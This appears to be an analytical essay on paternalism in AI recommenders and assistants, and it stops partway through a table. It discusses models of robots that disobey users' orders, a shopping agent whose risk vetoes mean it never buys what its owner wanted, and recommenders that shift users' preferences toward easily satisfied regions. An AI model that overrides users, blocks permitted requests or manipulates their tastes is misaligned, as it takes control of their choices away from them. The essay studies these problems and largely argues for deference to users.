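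An AI adviser could instead respond to the individual. Sunstein imagines a car that costs $800 more than the alternative and saves $8,000 in fuel over ten years. He cites a study in which buyers gave a dollar of future fuel costs only as much weight as 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. An AI adviser could ask what the buyer cares about, include fuel costs in the comparison, rank the cars as good, better and best, and leave her free to ignore the ranking. Sunstein acknowledges that other studies find buyers do pay attention to fuel costs, and he insists that present bias must be shown in each case.

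He classifies recommendation engines by how strongly they steer the user's choice. A mild one might recommend an option, a moderate one adds extra clicks or asks whether the person is sure, and a highly paternalistic one blocks the choice or makes it extremely difficult. A video app could do any of these when a user tries to play a clip.

The argument is more convincing for the car than for the clip. If the buyer has never worked out the fuel costs, the engine gives her information she lacked. A user choosing between the clip and the documentary already knows what both are, so steering her to the documentary requires assuming that her future benefits should count in full. Sunstein openly makes this assumption. He notes that if we regard a person as a series of selves, neglecting a later one isn't obviously irrational, but he proceeds on the view that she is one person who should add up her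 well-being over time. That view is close to the long-run criterion, and personalisation does not help justify it.

Sunstein (2026) argues in *Liberal AI* that choice engines could serve liberal values by respecting autonomy and dignity while correcting for missing information and bias, and that people might end up freer as a result.

Sunstein concedes that choice engines may be coarse, using only a few facts such as age and income. He also concedes that language models show some human biases and may have new ones that nobody has named, and that their designers may want people's money or time. To demonstrate, he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car and received ten tactics, including showing customers far more expensive cars first. He wants consumer protection law to cover these tools, possibly with bans on options that are clearly worse than another on offer.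 In *Liberal AI* he adds that illiberal AI already exists.

These concessions matter more for feeds than for car advice. A car buyer asks an adviser a question and can compare the answer with other advice. A feed starts recommending before the user has asked for anything, and the company that runs it often earns more the longer she stays.

### The danger of an engine that works

Brendan McCord, replying to Sunstein in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* (2026), raises an objection that better regulation would not resolve. He thinks the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. He quotes Sunstein's remark that "the words of On Liberty are epistemic, but the music is romantic", and accuses him of attending only to the words. A choice engine with better information than the chooser might defeat Mill's epistemic argument, but his romantic argument would still stand.

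McCord argues that people keep their judgement by using it. The better an engine performs, the more sensible it is to accept its advice, and the less its users practise judging for themselves. As their judgement gets worse, accepting the advice becomes more sensible still. After ten years, McCord argues, they can refuse any recommendation but have little ability to tell when they should. This also leaves them vulnerable if the engine's owner starts to exploit them. And the engine's definition of bias gradually becomes the standard by which they judge their own lives.

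As evidence, he cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high-school students with ChatGPT did 48% better on practice problems and 17% worse on a later exam without it. This supports the claim that people can lose practice by delegating. But in the same experiment, a tutor designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss, so the effect depends on how the tool works. The students were also learning mathematics over a short period, and nobody has followed people for a decade as they delegated their car purchases or choices of what to watch.

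The argument also needs some limit, since people have always delegated choices. Someone who trusts a film critic may use the time saved to think harder about her job. McCord worries about an engine that handles every significant choice, while a system that picks an evening's videos handles only a minor one.

The objection that paternalism discourages people from deciding for themselves applies to feeds that override users' requests based on their behaviour at least as much as to feeds that do so for their welfare. A feed that ranks by taps and viewing time already spares the user from deciding what she wants. She has to think about that to write "more science, fewer celebrities", and if the app then ignores her request, she learns that thinking about it was pointless.

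### Whether the machine can know enough

Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, set aside the philosophical objections and ask whether paternalists could know enough to succeed. Their model is Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners could never gather the scattered local knowledge that markets use. They say a paternalist would need to know:

- people's true preferences
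- how strong each bias is
- what people already do to counter their biases
- how the biases interact
- whether outside help would weaken people's own efforts
- how all of this varies between people

The video example shows how hard the first and last of these are. On Monday night, five users in six tap the clip. Three of those five would also have picked it on Sunday, while the other two had planned to watch the documentary, but the taps of both groups look the same. If the app treats every clip-watcher as biased, it causes the same loss of 0.83 units as the general ban, because it misclassifies a taste as a bias.

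Recommender systems can just as easily miss the steps people already take to counter their own biases. Rizzo and Whitman describe a worker who tends to drink away his wages and so takes a route home that avoids the bar. Similarly, a user might ask for ten science videos because she knows she will watch only two. An app that estimates her bias and adds its own correction would be correcting for a bias she has already allowed for.

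Rizzo and Whitman also doubt that there is one right degree of patience. The model with a single extra discount on the future is a convenient simplification. In early work by Thaler, people's implied annual discount rates were 345% over a month, 120% over a year and 19% over ten years, which leaves an analyst with many candidates for the true rate. Regret isn't a reliable guide either, because it changes over time. Rizzo and Whitman cite research by Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan in which guilt about indulgence faded, while regret about missed pleasures grew. Users surveyed the next morning could therefore wish they had chosen a documentary over a clip, but prefer the clip when surveyed years later.

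Personal data may weaken the objection. Rizzo and Whitman wrote about legislators, who know almost nothing about any individual. They cite a study by Joel Waldfogel in which people valued their own purchases 10% to 18% more per dollar than gifts they had received. Friends, siblings and parents chose worse than the recipients did, although partners and possibly grandparents did not. A platform with years of viewing records might predict tastes better than a sibling can. But on MovieLens, members predicted their own film ratings better than the system did.

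Data help most in telling users apart, since a record of choices made in advance can separate people who love clips from those who had planned something else. But the evidence that tapping on a clip might be a lapse then comes largely from what the user said beforehand, so it is an odd basis for overriding what she said. Even a complete record of the advance choice and the tap doesn't establish which one to follow.

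Rizzo and Whitman would be wary of her request too. They point out that people can say "I want to save more" without giving anything up, so the statement may express only a general wish. They would offer people more ways to control themselves and see which ones people use. Their objection is fair for a survey answer but weaker for a setting that the user knows will change her feed, because choosing it means giving something up.

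The objection that paternalists don't know what benefits people is stronger against removing options than against reordering them. A government that can't tell whether a ban would help can leave people to choose. A video app can't avoid ranking in the same way, because it must show videos in some order, and not knowing what benefits users doesn't justify ranking by watch time.

### How people restrict one another

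Rizzo and Whitman predict that paternalists who lack the necessary knowledge will substitute their own preferences. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, tested something close to this in a laboratory. In Cologne in 2018, they asked 303 people to act as "choice architects" for later participants, the choosers. Every option paid one sum on the day and another six months later, and taking more at once meant getting less in total. One menu offered these three options:

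- nothing now and €15 later
- €3 now and €10 later
- €5 now and €1 later

The architects decided which of three options the chooser could have, and had to leave at least one. They could also send a message or mark an option as inadvisable, so they could express an opinion without removing anything. Their decisions did not affect their own pay. The choosers ranked all the options without knowing which were available, so removing one could not spare them any temptation.

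Architects removed the least patient option in 32.7% of cases, the middle one in 11.6% and the most patient one in 5.1%. About 38% of architects never removed an option. In 65% of the cases where architects restricted a menu, they said the smaller menu was better for the chooser, so most of these restrictions were sincere paternalism.

The choice architects apparently restricted choosers because they disapproved of impatience in general, not to correct present bias. In some rounds the researchers delayed all payments by a week, so no one could be tempted by immediate money. The architects expected choosers to be more patient in those rounds but still restricted them at least as much as in other rounds.

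The architects also applied their own standards. Among those who set limits, the most patient set them about €1 tighter than the least patient, a fifth of the largest possible difference. Architects of all kinds overestimated how similar other people's choices were to their own. As a result, 29.5% of the most patient quarter underestimated how many choosers their limits would affect, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter. Information about what people actually chose did not reduce this bias.

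Ambuehl and colleagues found that the architects took some account of what choosers wanted, giving more freedom to people who said they were impatient and happy about it than to those who said they were impatient and regretted it. Participants also projected their own ideals outside the game. Non-smokers were more likely to support higher tobacco taxes in Switzerland, which they would mostly not pay because they lived in Germany.

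The participants were mainly students deciding about small sums, and professional designers might do better. The experiment also can't show whether the restrictions harmed anyone. Still, it gives reason to doubt the third premise of libertarian paternalism, because well-meaning people with nothing to gain imposed their own ideals on others and believed they were helping. A machine that learns from data might avoid their mistaken beliefs about what other people choose. But someone has to define a good outcome for it, and a designer who admires patience may well choose a target that rewards patience.

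### When the paternalist is a company's ranking system

A company's ranking system differs from the architects in Cologne, and from a cafeteria manager, in ways that mostly strengthen the case for deferring to users. One difference is that its interventions are hidden. A customer can see the cake behind the fruit, but a user can't see the science video that the ranking left out. The promise of easy exit fails because she can't refuse an override she doesn't know about, even if refusing would take only a few taps. A visible note saying that the app has moved some videos down, with a button to undo the change, would largely restore that easy exit.

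Personalisation makes overrides harder to detect, because users who compare their feeds expect them to differ. Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Harm* that personalisation can benefit consumers but can also harm them when they lack information or have biases, and that unsophisticated consumers are especially vulnerable. If an app can predict that a user will give in to a clip at eleven at night, it can use the prediction to protect her or to keep her watching.

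A badly chosen weight in a recommender system affects every user of an app at once, whereas a parent who misjudges what is good for a child affects one family. But a company can also apply an override to a random half of its users and later ask both halves about it, which few parents or legislators could do. This makes large errors easier to find, provided that the company looks for them and lets outsiders see the results.

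The company may also profit from overriding its users. The Cologne architects had no stake in what they decided, whereas a company that earns money from attention gains if it concludes that tired users need light entertainment. That conclusion might be true, but if it is false, the mistake raises revenue, and few people at the company have a reason to look for it. An override that reduces viewing time, such as ending the feed at midnight, is easier to accept as an attempt to help, though it may still be wrong for a particular user. The company should need much stronger evidence before it ranks clips above the science videos a user asked for and says this is for the user's own good.

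## Models of a system that learns from inconsistent users

Even a company that cared only about its users' good would have to infer what that is from what it can observe. Three papers model different versions of this problem. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2024) models a well-meaning platform that learns from viewing time. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who tries to train a platform that is designed to maximize her viewing time. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that takes orders from someone who sometimes gives bad ones.

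| Model | What the system observes | What it maximises | What counts as the user's good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | How long she stays | Time spent, as a stand-in for her good | What her reflective side wants |
| Shirali | Whether she starts each item | Time spent | What her reflective side wants |
| Milli and colleagues | Her orders | Its estimate of her good | Fixed values that she knows but does not always act on |

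In all three models, the user's preferences can conflict with her behaviour, but nothing the system does changes those preferences. Systems that do change preferences raise further problems. The entries in the last column are assumptions, and much of what the models imply about deference depends on them.

### The host who refills the bowl

A guest at a party finishes a bowl of chips. The host concludes that the guest wants more and refills it. The guest finishes that too, then goes home wishing they had eaten less. The host meant well but could see only that the bowl was empty. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

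Kleinberg and colleagues turn this into a model of a feed. Two processes share control of the user, one impulsive and one reflective. After each item, the impulsive process reacts first. If the item appealed to it, she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If not, her reflective process decides whether she stays. The reflective process also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it knows what a typical visit is like. Four quantities describe her situation:

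- *p*, the "moreishness" of the content, is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive process.
- *q*, its span, is the chance after each item that she still wants more.
- *v* is the average value of an item to her while she still wants more.
- *W* is the value of what she could otherwise be doing during one item.

A visit has two phases. In the first she still wants more. She has had enough with probability 1 − *q* after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each one gains her *v* − *W*. In the second phase she has had enough but keeps going for as long as each item happens to hook her. That adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs her *W* and gives her nothing. Adding the phases together:

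expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the second figure would be negative, she doesn't open the app, and both are zero. Now let *v* be 3 and *W* be 1, and see what happens when the platform changes its content:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
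| Holds her interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| A little harder again | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees only the number of items. Two of these changes double that number, but one doubles her welfare and the other halves it. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, sessions get longer until she abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

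Content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable, so moreish content is not always bad. Suppose that *v* rises steadily from 3 to 3.8 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1. The user's welfare then peaks at *p* = 0.5, where she watches six items and gains 11. A platform that removed everything moreish would give her only 10. One that maximised engagement would push *p* to about 0.93, where she watches almost nineteen items and gains nothing.

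Higher engagement can also leave a user worse off when the content isn't moreish. Someone who wants to pair a set of headphones with a phone is best served by one good video. If that video is worth 6 to her and the time each video takes is worth 1, she watches one video and gains 5. If the platform instead offers videos worth 2 each and she needs four of them on average, engagement quadruples but her gain falls to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement-maximising content can be worse for a user only if it is more moreish or holds her for longer with items of lower value. When little of the content is moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare. An operator therefore can't tell from session length alone whether a feed that overrides users' requests based on their behaviour serves them well.

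### What other signals would reveal

The simplest remedy is to ask users how much they wanted to watch. If the user in the fourth row says she wanted to watch five items and the log shows fourteen, the nine unwanted ones imply that *p*/(1 − *p*) = 9, so *p* is 0.9. The platform can also check whether people report more satisfaction after longer sessions. If *p* and *q* are equal, about half of a long session falls after the user has had enough, so longer sessions mean higher welfare only if *v* is more than twice *W*. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, that suggests the content is both valuable and moreish.

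Some behaviour is informative too. Long sessions and few visitors suggest that many people have decided to stay away. If the platform inserts a break, a user who still wants more will carry on, while one who is merely hooked may leave. If autoplay raises viewing of celebrity clips much more than viewing of science videos, the clips are probably more moreish. And if a growing number of users turn on break reminders while the platform optimises for engagement, its gains are probably making users worse off.

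Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that these inferences depend on the designer's beliefs about what a break or autoplay does. Those beliefs can be wrong. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports on a large short-video platform that ran a sleep-reminder campaign to reduce late-night use. Both late-night and overall use rose and stayed higher, although the campaign changed the ranking of only about 0.25% of the videos the platform recommended to affected users each day. The proposed explanation is that ordinary feedback had been too weak to make the recommender update what it had inferred about these users, and the reminders forced it to explore. A designer who expected reminders to work like the breaks in the model could have taken the increase as proof that people wanted to stay up watching.

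Under this model, a platform has reason to collect stated preferences even though they are scarce. A few thousand survey answers can't rank billions of items, but they can show for which kinds of content viewing time is a good guide. That conclusion depends on treating the reflective process as the user's real self, which Kleinberg and colleagues do openly. This assumption is close to the long-run criterion that many economists apply to present bias, and it has the same weakness. Someone who thinks impulsive enjoyment also counts would not call the last nine items a loss.

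The model also assumes, optimistically, that the user knows how moreish the app is. A user who underestimates *p* would keep opening an app that makes her worse off, and the platform would never see her quit.

### Asking for what one won't watch

Knowing what the reflective self wants doesn't settle what to recommend. One of the researchers behind Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, kept it for four months and returned it unwatched. (They finally saw it on a fifteen-hour flight.) In their model each item has some "enrichment", which is what the user really wants from it, and some "temptation", its immediate pull. She picks the option with the highest weighted sum of the two, and the options include whatever else she could be doing. With invented numbers, and weights of 0.4 on enrichment and 0.6 on temptation:

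| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Lively science video | 6 | 7 | 6.6 |
| Scrolling through another app | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |

If the platform recommends the documentary, she scrolls elsewhere and gets 1. If it recommends the lively video, she watches it and gets 6. But suppose the alternative is revising for an exam, which has enrichment of 10, temptation of 1 and a sum of 4.6. The lively video would then draw her away from revising, which is better for her, so the platform should recommend either the documentary, which she will ignore, or nothing.

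Anwar and colleagues prove that, with full information about items and alternatives, the best strategy is to recommend in each round the item with the highest expected enrichment, allowing for the chance that the user picks something else. In simulations and on film ratings from MovieLens, their method beat both a recommender that relied on users' choices and one that recommended the most enriching items regardless of temptation. The method departs from what a user literally asks for to serve the purpose of the request, which is the easiest kind of override to defend. To estimate enrichment, though, the method has to assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose one. If people rate documentaries highly because they like to think of themselves as documentary viewers, the method will overestimate how much documentaries enrich them.

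A platform that shows several items at once can sometimes avoid choosing between engagement and users' welfare. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) analyses a policy of placing risky but potentially very rewarding items next to popular ones. In its model, this policy greatly improves users' welfare without the platform measuring it, and a sufficiently patient platform loses almost no engagement.

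### A user who tries to train the feed

In Shirali's model, the platform aims only to maximize viewing time, and the user has to steer it. Her reflective process decides whether to start an item, and her impulsive process then decides how long she stays. The platform infers what kind of user she is from which items she starts or refuses, and recommends what it expects to hold her longest. She moves first by choosing how often to accept each kind of item. The platform, which has enough data to work out what users are doing, then makes its best response.

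Suppose a celebrity clip holds her for ten minutes and a science video, which she values more, for four. She always accepts the science video, so offering it earns the platform four minutes. If she accepts clips with probability *f*, offering one earns 10*f* minutes on average. The platform does better with the science video only if

10*f* < 4, so *f* < 0.4

She therefore has to refuse more than 60% of clips. If she refused only half, she would give up those clips and gain nothing, because the platform would still expect five minutes from a clip.

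Her task also depends on other people, because the platform starts each session with no information about what kind of user she is. Suppose that everyone else prefers clips but will accept either kind of item, and that the platform looks only one recommendation ahead. Opening with a clip gains six extra minutes from each of them. If users like her refuse every clip, opening with a science video gains four extra minutes from each of those users. The platform will therefore open with science only if users like her make up at least 60% of all users. Otherwise it opens with a clip, which she has to refuse to show that she is different.

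Whether that is worth doing depends on how far ahead she looks. Say a clip is worth 3 to her and a science video 4. If she accepts clips, she gets 3 every time. If she refuses the first one, she gets nothing now and 4 every time after that, since users who like clips never refuse them and one refusal gives her away. When she values each item at γ times the one before it, refusing pays if 4γ is more than 3. Shirali expresses this as a critical horizon, the number of items over which she must plan:

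1/(1 − γ) > (value of science video)/(value of science video − value of clip) = 4/(4 − 3) = 4

If her horizon is shorter than four items, she accepts every clip and the platform has no reason to offer anything else. If the clip were worth 3.8, she would need a horizon of twenty items. The burden is heaviest when the better option is only slightly better each time, which may well be usual with short videos. It is also heaviest for people who give little weight to the future, who are the most likely to want help.

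Suppose the platform adds a button that takes a small effort to press, which lowers her payoff by 0.2. By pressing it, she shows the platform what kind of user she is, so she no longer has to refuse every clip to do so. She can accept just under 40% of them, the most she can accept while keeping clips unprofitable. Her average payoff when offered the first clip rises from 0 to about 0.4 × 3 − 0.2 = 1, and the horizon she needs falls from four items to three.

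The effort itself does her no good, and in Shirali's formula the required horizon gets shorter as the button gets easier to press. The button helps because it lets her tell the platform something without giving up a video each time. But a platform that maximises viewing time has no reason to stop showing clips to someone who presses the button and then watches every clip for ten minutes. Under that objective, her stated preference matters only if she also refuses clips. She wouldn't need to refuse them if the platform gave requests their own weight in the ranking, as some field experiments have done.

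Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of item is worth to them and that the platform knows how every type of user behaves. A user's wants are fixed only within a session. In one of the paper's examples, someone wants calm music while working and, in the evening, a singer they like whose songs distract them from work. A platform that built a permanent profile from the working session would recommend the wrong music in the evening. The model therefore supports deferring to what the user wants in the current session, but it does not address whether a plan made on Sunday should bind the user on Monday night.

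### A robot that sometimes disobeys

Milli and colleagues consider a person who gives a robot an order in each round. She knows what she values but sometimes orders the wrong thing. Better orders are more likely than worse ones, according to the rule

probability of ordering *a* ∝ exp(value of *a* / β)

where a larger β means more random orders. The robot sees her orders, estimates her values from them and does whatever is best according to the estimate. The "autonomy advantage" is how much better it does on average than a robot that always obeys.

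With a correct model of the person, the best such robot's advantage is never negative, because it could always follow her order and departs from it only when its information favours something else. The robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying, and the advantage disappears only if she never makes mistakes. More erratic people have more to gain eventually, but the robot takes longer to learn from them because their orders are less informative.

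Suppose that each evening a user tells an agent to play either a documentary, worth 10 to her, or a clip, worth 6, and that she chooses the better one on eight evenings out of ten. An agent that always obeys gets her an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. A second agent starts with even odds on which video is better. Each order for the documentary multiplies the odds in its favour by four, and each order for the clip divides them by four. After eight orders for the documentary and two for the clip, the odds are 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. From then on the second agent plays the documentary whatever she says, and she gets 10 each evening.

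The result changes if she is exhausted on the two evenings when she orders the clip, and on those evenings the clip is worth 10 to her and the documentary 6. All ten of her orders are then right. The obedient agent gets her an average of 10 per evening, while the clever agent, which plays the documentary every time, gets her 9.2. The clever agent receives the same orders as before and reasons the same way, but its model doesn't include tiredness, so it treats her two orders for the clip as mistakes.

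Milli and colleagues find the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features the person cares about. A robot that lacked some of the features disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but eventually reached the full advantage. They conclude that designers should prefer overly rich models to overly simple ones, and that systems should err on the side of obedience until the models are good.

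They also propose a test for whether the robot's model is missing something. A robot that uses maximum-likelihood estimation, which picks the values that make the person's orders most probable, should follow almost any sensible first order, because some set of values would make that order the best one. So the robot obeys for ten rounds and checks whether its model can explain each order taken alone. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this protected the person when features were missing and did no harm when none were. The test would not help the exhausted user, though, because an agent that allows for the possibility that she likes clips can explain each order for the clip, and goes wrong only when it combines her orders from different evenings.

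The case for disobedience also depends on the user's errors being random, but present bias pushes them in one direction. If she gives in and picks a clip over a documentary nearly every night, an agent that models her errors as random will infer that she values clips more, and will override her rare requests for a documentary.

Later work on disobedience considers a different reason for it, that the system knows something the person doesn't. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026), a human gives instructions and an assistant with different information may refuse the harmful ones. The analysis identifies "safety traps", in which the assistant avoids harm indefinitely but never achieves what the human wanted. For example, a shopping agent that vetoes every purchase as risky protects its owner's money but never buys the shoes she wanted. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025)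 points out that writing tools already correct people's words without asking, and sets out five steps an agent should follow before overriding a command. It also takes up an argument by Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz that an agent can disobey only an instruction it understands. An agent that knows something the person doesn't can also, like Sunstein's car adviser, tell her and leave the choice to her.

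### Why behaviour can't separate wants from mistakes

Each of these models assumes a particular way that users go wrong. Learning this from data would be better, and *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) urges designers to infer people's mental states instead of only predicting what they will do. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine how people go wrong.

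They divide a person into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the actions that the two produce together. Armstrong and Mindermann then give the observer perfect knowledge of what she would do in every situation. Even so, for any reward function at all, there is some planner that would produce exactly this behaviour. An app that knew everything about the user's choices on Sundays and Mondays could still explain them in several ways:

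- She values the documentary and gives in to the clip on Monday.
- She values the clip, and on Sunday she plans for the person she would like to be.
- She values whatever she chooses at the time and makes no mistakes.
- She hates everything she watches and reliably picks what she likes least.

More data can't help, because every account already fits all of it. Scientists usually deal with such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and find that this doesn't help either. The third account is among the simplest possible, since it only restates her behaviour as a set of wants. Reversing the signs of both her wants and her planning turns any sensible account into one like the fourth and adds almost nothing to its length. A sensible account is probably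 longer than the third, because it has to specify every bias and its strength and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. The paper argues for this last step but doesn't prove it, and the whole result assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

In practice, a designer can rule out the fourth account by assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and they think people must share many such assumptions, since we constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree. But this one is too weak to rule out the first three accounts, which are the ones that matter for a feed. Bernheim and Rangel made much the same point in economics when they said that patterns of choice can't show which side is right about present bias.

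Asking users what they want doesn't entirely solve the problem, because an answer is also behaviour. A designer who gives answers more weight than taps must assume, as Anwar and colleagues do, that people are more reflective when they answer. That is often plausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

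Knowing the type of bias isn't enough either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies people who divide the value of anything *t* steps away by 1 + *t*. Such people can reverse their plans, as the user does with the documentary and the clip. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, their behaviour doesn't reveal enough about their preferences to identify the best policy for them, even when the observer knows how they discount. The paper adds that "best" is ambiguous for people whose plans and later choices conflict.

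In practice the observer's model of the bias will also be somewhat wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) acknowledges that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of such errors. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) derived exactly how far a person may depart from each standard model before the inferences fail.

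Experiments can recover some of the information about preferences that observation misses. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that researchers may be able to identify people's preferences by changing their circumstances and watching how they respond. It also explains that some predictions remain valid even when the preferences are uncertain. An app may be able to predict what users would do under a new layout without knowing which layout is better for them.

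*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the value of an experiment depends on the user's bias. Suppose 80% of a channel's videos are good, but the user registers only half of the good ones. She sees the channel as 40% good, so she behaves exactly like an unbiased user of a channel where 40% of the videos are good. Someone who sees only her choices can do no better than guess which of the two she is. Showing her a run of bad videos doesn't help, because both users recognise bad videos.

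A user with confirmation bias discounts bad experiences with a channel she already trusts, and Biechy and colleagues prove that she may stick with an inferior channel forever. A long enough run of bad videos would expose the bias, since an unbiased user would give up on the channel and she would not. But to find out whether it may override her choice, the platform would have to deliberately worsen a channel she likes, which needs a separate justification.

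## When recommendations change what people want

In the models so far, the user's wants stay fixed while a system tries to learn them. But a month of watching clips might change what she wants, so that she sincerely asks for more clips.

Recommendations that change what a user wants pose a different problem from inconsistency. When what she plans to watch on Sunday conflicts with what she taps on Monday, the app has produced neither the plan nor the tap. After recommendations have shifted her preferences, her requests, viewing and ratings may all agree, but they might have agreed on science instead if the app had shown her science. Her satisfaction can't show which feed was better for her, because either feed could have produced it.

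### A taste that wears away

Suppose the app shows her one video a night for ten nights. A science video is worth *s* to her, and *s* starts at 8. A clip is worth 12 − *s*, so it starts at 4. Each clip she watches lowers *s* by 1 until it reaches 0, while science videos leave it unchanged. The value of each feed depends on which taste an analyst uses:

| Taste used | Ten nights of science | Ten nights of clips |
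|---|---|---|
| Her taste at the start | 80 | 40 |
| Her taste on each night, added up | 80 | 84 |
| Her taste at the end | 80 | 120 |

An app that goes by her initial taste shows her science, and one that goes by her final taste shows her clips. An app that adds up her enjoyment night by night also shows her clips if it plans far enough ahead, because their value to her rises from 4 to 12. Over eight nights, though, science totals 64 and clips total 60, so an app that planned only a week ahead would leave her taste unchanged.

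She would also endorse whichever feed she got. After ten nights of clips, she would value ten nights of science at 0. After ten nights of science, she would value ten nights of clips at 40. Anyone who prefers the 120 to the 80 is comparing how strongly she enjoys things before and after her tastes change, and we can't infer from her choices how the two compare.

### Predicting a shift before it happens

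*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) proposed that designers should forecast such shifts before releasing a recommender and train it to avoid the unwanted ones. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues developed the method and tested it in simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022).

They represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers and each item as another list, and the user values an item more when its list matches hers more closely. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so they assume that the more she values an item, the more likely she is to choose it. They then train a neural network on records of what past users saw and chose. The network estimates a user's current preferences from her history, and is trained to make estimates that correctly predict her next choice under that assumption.

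Researchers can forecast the effect of a recommender that nobody has used yet by simulating it. In each round, a neural network estimates a user's preferences, the new recommender produces a list, and a rule for how she chooses picks an item, which joins her history for the next round. Running the simulation many times shows how her preferences would probably change. The forecast depends on the assumed choice rule, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that nobody can separate what people want from the mistakes they make using behaviour alone.

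A forecast doesn't say whether a shift is bad. Carroll and colleagues therefore measure how far it departs from a baseline that they consider fairly safe:

distance = (value of what she watches, by her shifted preferences) − (value of the same items, by her baseline preferences)

They propose two baselines. One is her initial preferences, which they call "very crude" because people change their minds for good reasons. By this measure, the ten nights of clips have a distance of 84 − 40 = 44. The other is the "natural" course of her preferences, which is ideally how her preferences would develop if she knew about all the content and could choose freely from it. No such user exists, so they substitute the preferences she would develop with a recommender that picks items at random.

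A random feed is a doubtful baseline for how tastes would change naturally, because its effect depends on the catalogue. If half the videos in the example are clips, a random feed lowers her taste for science by about 5 over ten nights. If nine in ten are clips, it lowers her taste almost as fast as a feed of only clips. A company could then make its own influence look natural by adding more clips to its catalogue.

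In the simulation, users drift towards preferences that are convenient, meaning easy to satisfy with what they expect to see. Carroll and colleagues also made users more predictable in some regions of taste than in others, so a recommender could gain by moving them there. They compared a myopic recommender, which considers only the next choice, with one that plans ahead, and then added a penalty for departing from both baselines. The scores are totals for a user over a whole run:

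| Value of what users watched | Myopic | Planning ahead | Planning ahead, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By their current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By their "natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement and shifted users' tastes toward one region, where they watched things they would once have found worthless. The myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree. The penalised recommender's lead in the lower two rows is unsurprising, since Carroll and colleagues trained it on those scores. Its drop in engagement of about 30% is more informative, and a company would notice it.

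A real company would have to use the network's estimates instead of users' true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the estimates correctly ranked the penalised recommender higher, but they gave the unpenalised one a total score of 7.17 when its true score was 3.36. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose a setting in which manipulation would benefit the recommender. The simulation therefore shows what a recommender would do to users who change in this way, but not whether real users do.

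### Eight objectives and their flaws

Two years later, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked which preferences a system should satisfy if its own actions can change them. In their framework, a person's "cognitive state" covers her preferences, beliefs and moods and determines how she scores each action, and the system's actions can change that state. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every state she could reach. The ten nights are ambiguous because science is best for someone with *s* at 8 and clips are best for someone with *s* at 0.

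In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy videos and scores the first one at −100. Watching it makes him a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the total of his scores, counting each as he gives it, will make him a conspiracy theorist if it plans more than two steps ahead. That seems clearly wrong, but someone who hates running at first and comes to love it could give the same scores, so we can't tell from the mathematics which influence is legitimate.

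Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. The last column below shows how each one applies to the ten nights. The baseline is a feed that alternates between science and clips.

| Objective | Taste that counts | What the app shows |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her taste each night | Ten clips |
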